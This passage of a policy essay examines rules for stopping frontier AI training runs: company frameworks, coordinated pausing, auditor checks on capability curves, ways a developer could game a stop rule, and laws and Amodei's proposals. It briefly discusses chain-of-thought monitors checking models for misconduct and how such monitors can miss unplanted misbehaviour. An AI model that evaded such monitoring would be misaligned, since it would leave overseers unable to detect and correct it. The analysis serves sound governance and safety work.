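OpenAI's trigger is the Critical capability level, which calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause development until the company has worked out further protections. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company combined test results with expert assessments before concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, so no test score triggered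 the August pause by itself.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. That is a slope ratio of 5 across models, compared with Anthropic's threshold of 2. METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9, is just below Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's. OpenAI may require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable protections. It must first acknowledge the change publicly and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and it must remain more protective than the rival.

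Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, in May 2024, that it would pause deployment or development, or add other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. Its 2025 versions rely more on safety cases, which internal committees review before release and, for some research abilities, before large-scale internal use. The company also said its adoption of these measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

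| Developer | Trigger | Who decides | If a rival goes ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "highly capable" model, in two situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The promise to delay lapses |
| OpenAI | A Critical capability without adequate safeguards | Company leaders, on a committee's advice | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level | Internal committees | The company may not apply the measures |

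None of these frameworks commits the developer to halt when the curve within a run jumps or bends.

### Fixed rules and human judgement

False alarms are the best argument for leaving the decision to people. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 49 of the rule's 67 alarms were false. The next table shows how many of the 67 would lead to a long stop under three ways of deciding, based on an assumed accuracy for the staff.

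| How the developer responds to an alarm | Long stops for real jumps | Long stops for false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Every alarm causes a long stop | 18 | 49 |
| Staff judge 80% of alarms correctly | 14 | 10 |
| Staff under pressure stop for 40% of real jumps and 5% of false alarms | 7 | 2 |

Staff with good judgement prevent 39 needless stops but miss four more real jumps. Staff under pressure cause even fewer needless stops, so managers may think these staff are doing well. But they also let runs continue after 11 real jumps, and if most of those jumps are harmless, the mistakes may go unnoticed.

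Anthropic's experience also supports relying on judgement. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests set in advance, because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also relaxed its three-month testing schedule, which had led teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

The case for a fixed rule is that people make worse decisions once they have a lot to lose by stopping. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would ruin his judgement, and a release date could have a similar effect on a developer. But an Anthropic board member, according to Semafor, defended the new policy as better than the company "tying [itself] to the mast".

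A fixed rule offers little protection if its author can rewrite it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls that revision the policy's most significant update yet. In July, Anthropic also revised its acceleration threshold, four months before saying it had met the threshold. Under the revised version, AI could speed up research greatly without meeting the threshold, as long as other factors kept overall progress from speeding up. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own framework as Astra approached the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

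These changes may have been sensible. Anthropic publicly explained its July revision and said the threshold had been hard to turn into a usable test. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the company had given up on hard commitments, but credits it for saying so instead of quietly breaking them. Still, both companies revised their rules as their models came close to triggering them, which is when a commitment is most useful.

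A developer can combine the two approaches by making a short hold automatic and leaving the decision on a longer stop to people. Someone who doesn't answer to the head of the project should have to approve the restart. If the reviewers disagree, the run should stay on hold, since otherwise a team could restart it by prolonging the argument.

### A common limit on loss

A developer that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki therefore proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Further limits would follow. He also wants shared norms for evaluating the models and testing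 their safety cases by the time anyone first uses them.

A limit of this kind needs no trend break, so it could stop a run that climbs smoothly past the frontier. But Pachocki leaves its main terms open:

- **The first limit.** He names no figure, not even the 0.68 to 0.70 at which he expects new transformative abilities.
- **The milestone.** He doesn't specify how well a new monitor would have to work. One that caught 99 percent of the misconduct planted in a test might still miss kinds that nobody had thought to plant.
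- **The verifier.** He names nobody to check the companies' measurements or confirm that they have reached the milestone.

A limit on pretraining loss alone would also leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. Pachocki mentions other measurements that could fix this, but the agreement would have to specify them.

A common limit also restrains the leader first. At its recent pace of 0.15 a year, OpenAI would reach a limit of 0.70 in about two and a half months. Microsoft, at 0.819 on the same text, would need about nine and a half months even if it improved as fast. If the milestone took a year to meet, both companies would have reached the limit by then, and OpenAI would have lost its whole lead on this measure. The delay might still be worthwhile, but the leader has a reason to ask for a looser limit or an easier milestone.

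### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that one developer's test results should stop the others. When a model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, its developer stops training it and notifies the other developers. All of them pause the development and release of similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. They resume after investigating the dangerous capability and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which have different weaknesses.

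| Version | What makes developers pause | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public may never learn of the failed test |
| Agreement | A commitment among the developers | It may break antitrust law |
| Shared auditor | An agreement to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | One auditor's mistake affects everyone |
| Legal duty | The law, probably with penalties | It applies only where the law does |

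Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint decision by the largest AI companies to withhold better models could look like such an agreement. A safety motive might not protect them, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

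Alaga and Schuett suggest that an auditor or other third party could notify the developers, which might avoid some of the antitrust concerns. The auditor could tell every developer to pause without showing any of them a rival's scores. A law requiring the pause would lower the antitrust risk further, because the developers would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves.

Coordination also makes false alarms more disruptive. If five developers each train three large models a year, and each run has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 54 percent. If every unconfirmed alarm stopped the whole industry, there would be a needless halt about every other year. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold, but leave open where to set it. It would be reasonable for an alarm to pause only the run that triggered it, and for other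 developers to pause only after an independent retest confirmed a dangerous ability.

### Checking a curve that the developer computes

To verify a capability curve, an outsider has to know that the scores are correct, that they come from the right checkpoints and that none are missing. The developer may have good reasons to keep both the model and the test data secret. An auditor could work around this in three steps:

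1. Before the run, the developer gives the auditor a fingerprint of the test questions, the scoring software and the written rule. This fingerprint, called a cryptographic hash, is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the files.
2. During the run, software sends the auditor a fingerprint of every checkpoint as soon as it saves one, so that the developer cannot later substitute a weaker copy.
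3. The auditor chooses checkpoints at random and recomputes their scores on the developer's own secure computers. It also adds some questions that the developer has never seen.

Suppose a run is tested at 42 checkpoints and the developer has falsified four of the scores. An auditor that rechecks 10 checkpoints has a 68 percent chance of finding at least one false score. Rechecking 20 raises the chance to 93 percent. Rechecking fails if the developer conducts a second run without the auditor's knowledge. Detecting that run would require reliable records of what all the company's accelerators were doing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, urges governments to speed up work on verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements.

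The auditor also needs enough access to check the whole run. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, but thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have given less in practice. Full access could expose trade secrets, so even a company with nothing to hide about safety has a reason to limit it. An evaluator who sees only selected checkpoints can confirm the scores for those checkpoints but can't rule out a capability jump elsewhere in the run.

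If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors may go easy on them. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could take their business elsewhere if a rating was too low. Penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee itself. Anthropic bars organisations with a financial stake in the company from acting as reviewers, and its trust must approve the choice. These rules help, but the company still proposes the candidates.

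An auditor who finds a problem may be unable to do anything about it. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". For an automatic stop, one such tool would be the power to keep a run paused until the developer answers the auditor's questions.

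### How a developer could avoid an alarm

Correct scores can still give a misleading curve. A developer that has tried its recipe on small models already has a good idea which abilities will improve, and could leave the tests for those abilities out of its index. Suppose a new recipe adds 10 points on five benchmarks and 1 point on fifteen others. The average gain is 3.25 points with all twenty and 1 point without the five. The developer could justify leaving out the five by pointing to errors in their questions, and those errors might be real.

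The developer can also make a stop less likely through its choice of axis. In the earlier example, scores rising from 50 to 90 percent had a slope ratio of 1.0 as raw percentages and 1.6 as log odds. A developer that expected its model to score in that range could choose raw percentages beforehand, so fixing the axis before the run doesn't entirely prevent this.

The interval between tests matters if the rule limits the gain from one test to the next. Suppose the limit is 6 points and the model gains 12 as compute doubles. Testing once per doubling would trigger the rule, but testing four times would show gains averaging 3 points and might not. The rule should therefore limit the gain per unit of compute. A true jump would still trigger the rule however often the developer tested, since all 12 points would fall between two consecutive tests.

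If the rule takes its baseline from the current run only, a developer could also avoid a stop by ending the run after a mild bend, starting another from the last checkpoint, and treating the steeper slope as normal. Fine-tuning the test copies of later checkpoints less would have a similar effect, because their scores would show less of what they could do. The auditor can prevent both by carrying the baseline over to any run that starts from an existing checkpoint and by preparing the test copies itself.

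A written rule probably won't anticipate every way a developer could get around it. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. Secret tests and unannounced checks are a better defence, because a developer can't tailor its choices to tests it doesn't know about.

### What current laws require

California, New York and the European Union all regulate frontier developers, but none of them requires a run to stop when its capability curve jumps or bends.

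Under California's SB 53, a large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote an automatic stop into that framework, California could enforce it. But the maximum penalty for one violation would cover only about five hours of compute on the $4.8-million-a-day run in the earlier example.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legal document. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its processes under the California and EU rules apply to released models and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, so they could largely exclude models still in training.

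New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties starting in January 2027. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. An earlier draft would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but would not have halted their training. The final version dropped the ban.

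The EU comes closest to requiring a halt. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and companies can show they comply by following the Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code agree to assess risk throughout development, and to continue only if they judge the risk acceptable by criteria they set beforehand. Those criteria could include an automatic stop. But the company writes the criteria and makes the first judgement, so regulators may not learn about a bad decision until after the run.

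The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) credits it with advocating industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by the end of January. Those standards could include a stop rule, but the reported terms cover auditors, safety teams and internal controls, and none specifies a signal that would halt training.

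### Amodei's proposals and the 14-day wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go further. On 30 November 2026 he proposed five principles for a law covering frontier companies. Two would require developers to submit to tests and to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. The other three concern who could stop or slow development.

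Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block internal training as well as releases if they posed an unacceptable risk. An agency would set capability thresholds with safety requirements for each, and block models that crossed a threshold without meeting its requirements. Amodei suggests CAISSI, the federal AI testing body, as the agency. He prefers this approach to a cap on compute, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no values for the thresholds.

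Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined administrative process when deciding whether to block a model. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders but might be slow. If a decision took 30 days, a 100-day run could complete 30% of its training before the agency ruled. An automatic hold would prevent this by pausing training until the decision. Amodei does not propose one, but it would fit his scheme.

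Amodei's proposal, modelled on bank supervision, would place evaluators from the government or government-licensed private organisations inside every frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee. The evaluators could see a capability curve during a run and check whether staff had changed the tests.

The last measure is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This is meant to keep a new model from immediately speeding up the development of its successor. The agency could lengthen the period, and there would probably be exceptions for safety work. Training could continue during the wait, so the measure would not limit overshoot within a run, but it would give people time to test the finished model. A noisy benchmark could not trigger it by mistake, because it doesn't depend on detecting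 a trend break. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on upcoming models. The Straits Times' article of the same title reports that Amodei may lengthen the period over time. A thorough assessment of dangerous abilities takes about 14 days, so the current period leaves no time to fix any problems found.

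Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as improving capabilities and which counts as safety research, which is exempt from the wait. The boundary is unclear, since a better method of training a model to follow instructions could serve both purposes. Embedded evaluators with access to the records could inspect how staff used the model.

Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. In June his company had argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, as Scientific American reported. The two positions are compatible because Amodei opposes stopping now but would let the government stop particular training runs.

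### Critics who want stronger measures

Some critics say the waiting period would gain too little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated its effect with a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model.

| Measure | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
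|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The two estimates are similar, but both depend on the same group's assumptions, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also gives wide ranges and assumes that companies would apply the wait to every small improvement. The delay would be shorter if they applied it only to large ones. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on these estimates the waiting period would add only a few months.

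Lifland disagrees more broadly with a rule that blocks a model only when its safeguards fall short. He would rather limit the compute companies may spend on AI research, partly because judging whether a model is safe enough requires a science of risk assessment that is still immature. He thinks giving the government the power to block training makes contested judgements unavoidable, but he still prefers it to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work. Ideally, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China.

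Compute is easier to measure than a capability curve, and a limit on it has no false alarms in the statistical sense. But the limit restricts harmless research along with dangerous research, and it allows a sudden gain from a better algorithm if compute stays below the limit. An automatic stop has the opposite strengths, so adopting one is not a reason to reject the other.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would still need a way to recognise these models before their training ended, using tests on checkpoints and forecasts from small runs.

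### Critics who fear lost ground or state control

Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, makes two objections that deserve an answer. The first is that the law would bind only American companies, while Chinese developers, some of them close behind, carried on. The second is that Anthropic would benefit from rules modelled on its own practices, with auditors drawn from a community it helped to build.

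ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges the first objection. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind and estimates they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the gap might not shrink. Restrictions on compute or automated research would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. An automatic stop is closer to those restrictions than to a delayed release, because it slows development itself. A few short holds would take little of a six-month lead, but one six-week stop would take about a quarter of it if Chinese developers kept their pace.

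The second objection is partly right. Few people outside the AI companies have the skills to audit a training run, and many who do have worked with those companies. That is a reason for strict conflict-of-interest rules and several competing auditors, not for letting developers audit themselves. Hot Air also complains that draft legislation from Anthropic defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of what it says today's leading models use. But Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a much higher threshold could exempt some models the law is meant to cover. A definition based on test scores would avoid this problem but would be easier to game.

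Other critics worry about what the government would do with the power to stop a run. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects states to take more control of frontier AI because the security risks are real, but warns that this could put the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. He favours security measures that distribute some of the power. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, given how badly a government might do it. They would set thresholds in advance for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

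The design of a stop rule can reduce the danger of misuse. An official who could halt any run on a vague suspicion could punish one company or favour another. A trigger written in advance makes that harder, and a time limit would make it harder still. For example, a hold could expire after 30 days unless the agency published its reasons and a court could review them. But the agency could still keep a company's model on hold indefinitely by finding a new reason every month.
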